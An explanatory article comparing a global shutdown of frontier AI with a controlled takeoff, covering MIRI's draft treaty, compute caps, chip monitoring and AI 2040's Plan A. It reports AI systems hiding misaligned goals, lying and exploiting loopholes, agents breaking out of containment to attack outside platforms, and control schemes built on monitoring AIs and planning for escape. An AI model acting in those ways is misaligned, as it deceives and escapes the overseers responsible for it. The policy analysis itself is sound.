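# Controlled takeoff or shutdown: two strategies for managing the arrival of transformative AI

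## What the two strategies are and where the debate began

Controlled takeoff and global shutdown are two proposed strategies for managing the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Both assume that the major powers, above all the United States and China, have become willing to restrain frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time) and must decide how. In a global shutdown, they stop frontier development everywhere and enforce the stop, perhaps leaving existing systems in use where they seem safe. In a globally controlled takeoff, they limit and inspect frontier development but let it continue slowly, and researchers use the improving systems to work on making their successors safe.

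This is still hypothetical. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a shutdown agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but conceded that the political will for it did not yet exist. Advocates on both sides work out the details anyway, because they think the will could appear suddenly. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) appeals to Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that it favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

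### Takeoff, alignment and compute

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. It could be short, because once AI systems can do AI research, each generation helps to build the next. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement and, in its runaway form, an intelligence explosion. Alexander fears that only a year or two might separate a basically normal world from one controlled by a superintelligence that nobody understands. Some people use "takeoff" more narrowly. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, equates it with the full automation of AI research and development, which comes near the start of takeoff in the broader sense.

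Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Newspapers often define it more generously. The Indian Express, for example, describes it as making sure that a system does what is best for humans. A system could serve its owner faithfully and still harm everyone else, so questions about who controls AI would remain even if the technical problem were solved. Alignment is also hard to confirm. Kokotajlo points out that a capable system with the wrong goals might understand its situation and hide those goals until it no longer needed to, so developers cannot simply test for them.

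Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Most proposed limits are on training compute because it requires chips, which come from a small number of suppliers and are mostly housed in very large data centres. The Korea Times opinion piece *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States, 15 per cent in China and about 5 per cent in the European Union. If those figures are roughly right, the US and Chinese governments have jurisdiction over about nine-tenths of that capacity.

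Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that yield the same capability from less compute, weakens any fixed limit on operations. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at C operations while methods become g times more efficient each year. After t years, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken C × g^t operations on the day of signing. If g were 2, for illustration, the cap would after five years permit capabilities that took 32 times as much compute at signing. Anyone drafting a limit therefore has to decide what to do about research as well as chips.

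### What restraint is for

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself alone, gives a compact account of what restraint is supposed to achieve. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three "security factors":

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of development carries.
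- Capability restraint is the ability to steer development, and to hold it back when safety requires that.

The case for restraint follows from how safety research, risk evaluation and restraint depend on one another. At each stage, somebody has to work out how to make the next generation of AI safe before anyone builds it. If that work takes eighteen months and competition leaves only six, faster safety research might close part of the gap, and restraint has to supply the rest. Without risk evaluation, nobody would know that the work takes eighteen months. Carlsmith adds that restraint is still needed even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment research, because it still matters how much time they have.

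A critic can deny that continued development could realistically kill or disempower humanity. Carlsmith is arguing against people who accept that it could but still oppose restraint. In cases where survival depends on slowing down, he says, their plan amounts to dying. This is a good argument for having the option to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes", but a weaker one for any particular treaty, as Carlsmith accepts. For him, the hard questions are whether real international restraint is feasible and whether it would do more good than harm. Restraint might concentrate power, give authoritarian states an advantage, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. It might also build up an overhang, a stock of chips or methods that allows a sudden jump in capability once the restraint ends.

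Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which means halting further progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving a further step once developers have made it safe enough. A shutdown needs only red-lighting while it lasts. A controlled takeoff needs both, with alignment research in between, so it depends on all three security factors from the first day. Its inspectors must judge whether a particular system is safe enough to build on. A shutdown postpones that judgement, and only a permanent halt would avoid it. Carlsmith warns that if a worldwide halt cannot last long, the questions about safety research and approvals could become urgent quite quickly.

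### Who takes part, and what they do with the chips

In autumn 2025 Raymond Arnold, who writes about AI safety under the name Raemon, published an essay comparing the two strategies directly. He gives both the same early step: governments gather the specialised chips that train and run AI into places that others can easily monitor. In the exchange with readers that followed, he described control over compute as a spectrum, which runs from the widest agreement to the loosest:

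1. Every country agrees to consolidate and monitor its compute.
2. A few powers do so, for example the United States, Britain and China.
3. One bloc does so among its own members, for example the United States, Britain and Europe.
4. The United States does so by itself.
5. Individual companies are merely somewhat careful and somewhat cooperative, as the occasion arises.

Arnold called the bottom end an "ad hoc semi-controlled semi-slowed" takeoff. He thought an outcome somewhere in the middle would probably still be better than the present.

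Shutdown does not appear on this ladder because the ladder measures who takes part and how firmly they are bound, not what they may do with the chips. Under a shutdown, nobody may use the gathered chips for frontier development, though operators might still run existing models that seem safe. An international body might also have to approve research into new algorithms, with frontier algorithm research banned. Arnold admits that such a ban would be hard to enforce, but he expects it to reduce this research sharply because no company could openly spend billions on illegal work. Under a controlled takeoff, frontier research continues slowly on the same chips, and closely guarded frontier systems do much of the alignment work.

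On Arnold's account, the strategies diverge only after governments have taken an extremely expensive step together. He argues that people who call a shutdown impossible often regard a controlled takeoff as realistic, even though any government that had agreed to foreign inspection of its chips would already be taking AI far more seriously than governments do now. Arnold leans towards shutdown but considers a controlled takeoff much better than the status quo.

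One of his readers did not accept the shared first step, and proposed that the United States and China each run one or two public projects, ban all others, and monitor how chips are used without moving them. Another preferred a controlled takeoff because it slows all of the development leading to superintelligence, whereas a shutdown might end after some years and the remaining development would then be rushed. That reader still thought a short shutdown made sense as preparation for a controlled takeoff, so the two strategies can also be used one after the other.

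### From the 2023 letter to Plan A and Plan S

The public debate began with a much smaller demand. On 29 March 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the signatories of an open letter had called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the letter, clarified in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the call covered neither AI research as a whole nor systems already on the market.

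Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed the letter, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not. Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who work on AI ethics, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical threats instead of present misuse. Amodei has since said that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world, and he compared studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

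By the time Arnold wrote, the question had shifted from whether to stop for a few months to what a lasting restriction should allow. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty setting out the shutdown position. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research.

The most detailed statement of the other position came in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project previewed *AI 2040* to reporters, as Axios described in *First look* (2026). The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a forecast that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* is instead a recommendation. In its main storyline, Plan A, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presented a shutdown, Plan S, as an alternative,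 and it uses Plans B, C and D for strategies with progressively less political will behind them. In the discussion after publication, an author wrote that the AI Futures Project regarded Plan S as a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". According to the same discussion, however, Plan S received only a short scenario, which its author deliberately left without a definite outcome, so *AI 2040* does not test one plan against the other.

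Journalists tended to blur the two strategies. Semafor described Plan A as a temporary pause in frontier research, but in the scenario companies keep training stronger models under a rising limit for several years, and stop only when the models are near the level of the best human experts. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers".

Industry leaders joined the debate on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to pace the frontier. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Amodei's three steps follow Arnold's ladder from the bottom up: outside evaluators with lasting access to each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with China.

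Governments did not follow. Three days after the essay, Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that experts doubted the coming summit between the American and Chinese presidents would produce a slowdown. The summit produced an "incident line" for AI emergencies but no slowdown, according to The Brussels Times' opinion piece *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. On 30 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Under the proposal, developers would show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The thresholds resemble Carlsmith's green-lighting, but OpenAI offered them as shared industry standards, which puts them near the bottom of the ladder.

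### The pace of AI in late 2026

Rapid progress in AI has made the debate more urgent. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that over four years, models went from struggling to write a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Progress in coding matters more than progress in most other fields because so much of AI research consists of coding. In September he reported that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. He also cited an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of containment and attacked outside platforms, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

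Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research and development is the end of 2028. This is one forecaster's judgement, and Amodei is not disinterested, since, as The Brussels Times observes, a slowdown that also bound China would freeze the race while the United States still leads. But both men describe a problem that today's politicians would have to deal with, and on Kokotajlo's dates a treaty that took five years to negotiate would come too late.

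The delays under discussion range from weeks to decades. Amodei disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Plan A aims at ten years, and one participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario spoke of a Plan S that would buy more than twenty-five. No company could wait that long with rivals a few months behind it, which is why both strategies depend on governments.

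All of this assumes that the technology is as close and as powerful as its developers believe. Alexander acknowledges that if AI is only on course to produce a few clever innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and the choice of plan hardly matters.

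## The case for a global shutdown

Some supporters of a shutdown are nearly certain that superintelligence would be fatal. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building it with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty is the most detailed version of the shutdown position, think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be enough to justify a shutdown. They argue that societies already take strict precautions, for example in the nuclear industry, against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

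In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These estimates are guesses about something that has never happened. Even if 10 per cent is correct, a halt would be justified only if it lowered the overall danger, including the danger of war over the halt itself.

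### Alignment, irreversible mistakes and time

An AI system's behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights. Nobody can yet tell from the weights how the system will act in unfamiliar situations, or edit them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still fail at much easier problems, such as stopping models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their tasks. These failures are good evidence that present training methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence about how hard alignment would prove after years of determined work.

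Engineers usually learn from failures, but an AI system able to disempower humanity could also prevent anyone from correcting it. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted biological attacks or a surveillance state, whereas misaligned superintelligence would allow no second attempt. They also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at capability levels where recovery is impossible, so success in aligning weaker systems would offer limited reassurance.

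Nobody knows where that level begins. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff edge, when the driver knows only that the edge is getting closer. Stopping early is also easier in practice, because governments need only control training before a dangerous system exists. Afterwards they must also control inference (running a trained model) wherever somebody has a copy.

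Because of the same uncertainty, Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short. Leaders could end the halt early if the problem turned out to be easy. Scher and colleagues reject a short pause in which early human-level AIs do the alignment research, because those systems might be too weak for the job or untrustworthy.

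A halt that lasts until certain conditions are met, rather than until a set date, already has public backing. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that more than 700 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon, had signed a letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until it was reliably safe and had public support. Tens of thousands more signed later. The MIRI draft, which followed in November, proposes how governments could meet this demand.

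### The coalition and the training caps

The draft starts with the United States and China because neither could stop the race alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The two powers would therefore form an Executive Council, which could admit other members and would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would handle the details. In an emergency, the Body's director-general could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other states would have a material reason to join, since only members could operate large groups of AI chips or buy the equipment to make them. Taiwan, which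 produces most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it does under the nuclear non-proliferation regime.

The main limits are on training compute:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand, open its code and data to inspection, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It may use only methods from an approved list.
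- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
- For models that predate the agreement, further training may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

The 10^24 FLOP cap is below the compute used to train frontier models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. Those models would stay in circulation because many developers had published the weights, which no government could recall. The separate cap on further training is meant to prevent large upgrades to them. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They describe all their figures as best guesses, open to revision.

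### Why the chip limit is sixteen

A training cap won't work if people can break it in secret, so the draft treaty requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Governments would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to register all larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Big data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, if inspectors had access.

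The number 16 comes from the training caps. The drafters assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their peak speed, so one H100 performs about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second and sixteen perform about 1.58 × 10^16. At that rate, 10^24 operations take 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years. By the same calculation, a cluster twice as large would take half as long.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
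|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |

The largest permitted private cluster could thus complete an unreported run of 10^22 FLOP in a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level. Somewhat larger clusters are a harder problem if their owners hide them. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find 100,000 chips easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. A hidden cluster of 100 chips would reach the prohibited level in about four months. With 2025 methods, a run of that size would produce nothing beyond what already existed, so the evasion would matter mainly if methods improved.

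### The ban on research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, the training cap would in effect be 243 times looser after five years, and the chip limit would weaken just as fast. To give the same protection after three years, the chip limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one. Governments would soon have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong to try.

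Progress also comes in sudden jumps that averages don't show. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could come with little warning, and an approach outside deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

For these reasons the draft restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered computers, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. A division of the Coalition Technical Body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to permit under monitoring. Members could not fund, publish, teach or host prohibited research, and each would have to set domestic penalties strong enough to deter it.

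The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. No court has settled whether that rule is constitutional. AI would be harder to contain, since the relevant knowledge has already spread through private companies and published papers. Scher argues that a ban on AI research is "only a little crazy" given such precedents, but he concedes that checking compliance is one of the plan's weak points.

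### What people could still do with AI

People could keep using the chatbots that exist when the treaty takes effect, and factories could keep making AI chips under supervision. Developers could also build systems for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars. The Coalition Technical Body could approve exceptions for such work, or for safety evaluations, even above the 10^24 cap.

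Supporters think people could still get most of what they want from AI under a shutdown. Anthony Aguirre's *Close the Gates* (2023), a related proposal not to build superhuman general AI, argues that nearly all the benefits are available without it, and that humanity can pursue any others later, carefully and by collective decision.

Whether a treaty can let existing models keep running depends heavily on when governments sign it. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that the models of the day were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has since begun, a treaty signed now might also have to restrict how people use models already trained. Scher and colleagues had expected controls on inference to be more invasive, and had warned that checking what chips are used for might become impossible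 if capabilities advanced too far first.

### From a joint declaration to the use of force

Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to the treaty, which they call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on important systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate the caps and test verification methods only after taking these steps, and the full treaty would come last.

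The "incident line" from the 2026 summit would fit among the early steps. This route resembles the history of arms control, which was slow. The drafters say the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) took nine years of intermittent negotiation. That pace conflicts with their warning that every delay spreads chips further and makes them harder to track.

Once the treaty was in force, a country facing an accusation would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. Other pressure could include asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

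If such measures failed, or an emergency left no time for them, members could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Members could use them against one another and against countries that had never joined or had withdrawn. The attacker would have to state its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had gone, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences in advance.

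The cited precedents include Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In both cases, nuclear-armed states attacked a weaker country without nuclear weapons. The treaty would have much less force between the United States and China. Because the Council decides by consensus, either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and the threat of attacking a nuclear power.

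Scher's partial answer is that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else, so a government that understood this would have no reason to cheat. But a government that believed it could control the system would still have a strong reason to cheat, and governments could easily disagree about whether they could control it.

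### What the time is for

Scher and colleagues propose a halt first, to give governments time to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous. They list alignment, economic and geopolitical disruption, misuse and the concentration of power. They say the list may change as people learn more, and suggest that restrictions might lift only after alignment researchers have years of proven success.

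The caps would prevent alignment researchers from building a series of stronger models and testing their ideas on each. Researchers could still study existing models, run small experiments and do conceptual work, for example on what it would mean for a system much smarter than its overseers to share their aims, and what evidence could establish that it did. Such conceptual work needs few chips and may need a lot of time, but nobody could test it on the systems it was about.

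Some supporters of a long halt would also use the time to make people more intelligent, in the hope that smarter researchers could solve alignment. The drafters' list leaves this out, as does Plan S, and a reader asked why after *AI 2040* was published. One participant in that discussion expected reprogenetics, meaning genetic selection or modification before birth, to raise intelligence by two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points, and thought gains of three to six standard deviations fairly likely. The main doubt was whether the effects of many genetic changes would keep adding up at such extremes. If not, the gains could be much smaller.

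Enhancing adults looks even harder. Another participant called their own earlier published proposal for it "very overly optimistic" and said it would need major breakthroughs in gene editing and in delivering the edits. One *AI 2040* author doubted that brain–computer interfaces would add three or four standard deviations.

Timing is another obstacle. The same participant thought it quite likely that inherited genetic changes would become workable within a couple of decades. If that took twenty years and the children needed about twenty more to become researchers, their work would begin about forty years after the halt began. A quicker breakthrough would shorten the wait, but children enhanced before birth would still be too young to contribute during a halt of five or ten years.

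### Shorter, longer and harder halts

Plan S calls for a halt of at least three to five years, although the steps it lays out would keep the halt in place for about a decade. Its authors expect AI progress to slow at least tenfold, so that ten years would bring no more than one year's progress at the old pace. Like the MIRI draft, the plan bans research on new algorithms, and they hope computer scientists would come to see such work as biologists see human cloning. They consider Plan S simpler than Plan A and harder to get wrong. But they fear that opposition from AI companies could prevent it from starting, and they suspect that whatever followed the halt would look much like Plan A.

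The halt in the MIRI draft has no end date and could last decades. Stop AI, a civil resistance group, goes further and wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. It wants to prevent mass job losses as well as misalignment, so a solution to alignment would not be a sufficient reason to resume development.

Another proposal, from a reader of *AI 2040*, is for the powers to destroy a large share of existing AI chips, along with the factories that make them and the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. They would also destroy the equipment for building those machines and disperse the teams who know how to build them. A milder version would end production of lithography machines and gradually retire those in use, so that the stock of chips would wear out over the years.

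The chip industry is concentrated enough to make this conceivable. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chips require, and Scher estimates, somewhat speculatively, that about three factories produce the main processors for AI chips. Rebuilding might take a decade or more, according to Scher and colleagues, and other countries would have time to notice and intervene. They still decided against it, because they believe inspectors can track chips and because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. It would also disrupt smartphone chip production, which uses some of the same manufacturing processes.

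One *AI 2040* author thought that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that it would make an undetected project more powerful. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might have no competitor in a world that had given up its chips. It could spend ten years improving its algorithms while governments argued about how to restart, and end up a few years away from automating AI research. The author did not think it obvious whether this risk would outweigh the benefit of making new projects slower to start.

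### The costs its drafters concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would forgo some benefits of AI, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, burden companies and financial markets, and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

The commercial cost of a shutdown alone would be a serious political obstacle. Scher compares the AI industry with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricted. The CFC market was on the order of $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion when he spoke. Market size and share value measure different things, and Scher puts the real gap at very roughly thirtyfold, which is still large enough for companies and investors to fight an AI treaty much harder.

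Scher and colleagues respond to the objection about authoritarianism by arguing that the present course is worse. They think that if a company managed to build an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people could control it. A halt would leave time to create institutions first. They accept that governments could abuse powers to track researchers and inspect computers, and propose narrow legal authority, public disclosure and multilateral control as safeguards. These safeguards would be easier to maintain in countries with independent courts than in China, whose government would be one of the two leading members.

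They answer every drawback on the list by saying that racing towards superintelligence carries greater risks. That is a strong argument against an uncontrolled race, but they have less to say against slow development under joint inspection. They argue mainly that regulators and international bodies know no better than companies how to align advanced AI, and that relying on early AI systems to find out would be a gamble. A reader could accept their case against racing and still think that researchers would learn how to align advanced systems sooner by building them slowly than by waiting.

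## The case for a globally controlled takeoff

Supporters of a controlled takeoff think a year of safety work achieves more when researchers have better AI. A system just short of the dangerous level would give better evidence about dangerous systems than today's models can, and it could do much of the research itself. International restraint may last only a limited number of years, and supporters think governments would waste many of them by stopping now. They think governments should allow development to continue up to the most capable AI they can still control, and do most of their waiting at that level.

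In a comment reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic of slowdowns, objected to a controlled takeoff by asking what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model, safe. Thomas Larsen, the lead author of *AI 2040*, answered that his team recommends scaling quickly to systems as capable as the top human experts and pausing only then. Tabarrok's question ends up supporting a controlled takeoff, because it is harder to answer for people who want an immediate halt, whose researchers would have only the existing models to learn from.

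Alexander imagines billions of expert-level AIs putting tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. Ten thousand human researchers working for thirty years would supply 300,000. This comparison overstates the AIs' advantage, because experiments take time no matter how many researchers there are, and because an AI with hidden aims might produce work that is worse than useless. But even if only one ten-thousandth of the AI labour were sound, it would still exceed the human total.

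*Introducing Plan A* argues that going more slowly than safety requires is also dangerous. The agreement might collapse, or a secret project might catch up. Chips and methods will also keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, no government will be able to verify that others are complying. Meanwhile, the world remains exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that advanced AI might help prevent. Because of these dangers, Alexander thinks development can be delayed by decades at most. He therefore wants it to go as fast as it safely can, and says the AI Futures Project would change its timetable if the safe pace turned out to be slower or faster.

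### A deal in 2029

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a story because it thinks most AI policy proposals turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to describe plausibly how they would succeed. In the story, the group recommends a policy and predicts its consequences.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the scenario year by year. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI dominates the 2028 election. In 2029 the American president proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. The Chinese government fears unemployment, instability, rogue AI and what the United States might do with superintelligence if it got there first. Alexander adds that China is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. The scenario assumes that the United States decides wisely, but is meant to show every other country behaving as it realistically would.

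The first measures are crude. Major chip owners and manufacturers declare their purchases and sales, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops, although companies can keep running existing models. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, gives the length of this halt as about six months and compares it to the MIRI proposal. Plan A therefore opens with a short shutdown, during which the two governments install the equipment they need to monitor each other. By the end of the year, most other countries have joined them in a group called the Consortium.

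In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, training resumes in January 2030, provided the governments are confident by then that they can prevent the theft of model weights. A follow-up post on open research questions allows for a longer pause if they are not yet confident. The governments do need to agree eventually on whether such theft is possible, because otherwise the opening halt would have no natural end.

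### From the restart to superintelligence

The Consortium restarts development under four principles:

- Slow down whenever that is necessary for high confidence in safety.
- Make almost all AI research public.
- Let many companies in many countries catch up with the frontier.
- Prefer kinds of progress that governments can reverse.

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek remain in business and sell access to their models, but they train those models in data centres that American and Chinese auditors monitor. The two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. At each stage they have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which algorithms to allow, and whether a line of safety research is worth the extra capability it would bring. Other countries join as observers with little formal power, and in return they get access to the AIs, data centres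 on their territory and a share of the wealth.

The plan is much less clear about how the governments would reach these decisions. Its basic rule is that countries see one another's research, discuss anything they dislike and perhaps agree to ban it. *Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the AI Futures Project scenario, objects that this is only half a deal, because the plan explains in detail how governments would see what was happening but gives them no procedure for deciding what to do about it. A ceiling that moves every year needs such a procedure far more than a fixed one does.

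In 2035, five years after the restart, the best AIs equal or surpass top human experts in every field, and the Consortium pauses further increases in capability. The proposal is based on the view that people could still control these AIs even if the AIs had the wrong goals. The AIs work in heavily guarded data centres. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to human monitors, and teams of attackers keep testing the defences. Researchers also create some misaligned AIs on purpose, under very strict conditions, to see what they would do. If an AI escaped anyway, people would be ready to bargain with it. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the Consortium pauses at the highest level of capability where safety does not yet depend on having solved alignment.

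Researchers use the next five years to try to solve alignment. They begin with AIs they do not trust and get enough useful work from them to build AIs that will do alignment research honestly. Those AIs then do most of the remaining work. At best, they replace today's systems with designs simple enough for mathematicians to prove things about. Control has to last throughout this period, but Hamamoto notes that in the scenario, safety cases based on control begin to reach their limits before alignment is ready to replace them.

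Around 2040, when confidence in alignment is very high, regulators start to lift the restrictions. Alexander separates two decisions. Governments first give trusted AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that no human can use such weapons in a coup or a reckless attack, while people continue to make ordinary policy. The second decision, to build superintelligence, requires a stronger proof of safety and could come much later. It follows soon after in the story, but he says this is for narrative flow, and that the aligned AIs should have until 2100 if they want that long to be sure. According to thezvi, the authors would prefer a slower handover than the one they depict.

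By the end, humans could not shut the AIs down even if they wanted to. Scher and colleagues warn about mistakes that nobody can correct, and their warning applies to this step as much as to an uncontrolled race. Plan A delays this step until researchers have studied expert-level AI for years, which is a bet that they will have learned enough by then.

### Total research transparency

The proposal's most unusual policy is total research transparency. Under it, companies can train new models only in special research data centres, and the public can see nearly everything that happens there, including code, experiments, training runs and the AIs' written reasoning. Anyone can buy computing time in these centres and test the latest models on the same terms as the companies' own staff. Separate data centres run approved models for customers, whose ordinary use stays largely private.

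The plan would keep model weights secret, even from the researchers, because a thief could use them to speed up a covert project or cause other harm. It would limit the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte per second, auction that capacity, and publish a copy of everything sent. Alexander says stealing the weights over the network would take decades. The limit alone would not ensure this for every model, since one megabyte per second is about 32 terabytes a year, enough for 16 trillion weights at two bytes each. Protecting a model of that size would depend heavily on outsiders noticing the theft in the public record.

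The supplement compares this arrangement with two more secretive ones and with a shutdown. It describes its leak figures as very rough guesses.

| Arrangement | Who can see the research | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | New training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | About 67% | Yes |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at a secure site, who publish redacted reports | About 47% | Yes |
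| Algorithmic security | Only researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or communicate with anyone outside | About 14% | Yes |
| Shutdown | Nobody, since large-scale research has stopped | Not applicable | No |

The plan calls for publishing research, the option that reveals the most, because its authors worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. If research stayed secret, officials judging a safety case could consult few experts with up-to-date knowledge outside the companies they regulated. Publication would let academics, rival companies and courts check the same evidence. It would also expose any attempt by a company or government to train secret loyalties into a model.

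Outside experts have far less information today. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* is by a researcher at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models. The researcher had just led a study of the risk that AI companies could lose control of their systems. METR had to choose its questions in advance and justify each one. Company lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all of them. One METR employee tested a company's defences from inside and spent three weeks hiding what he learned there from his own manager. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

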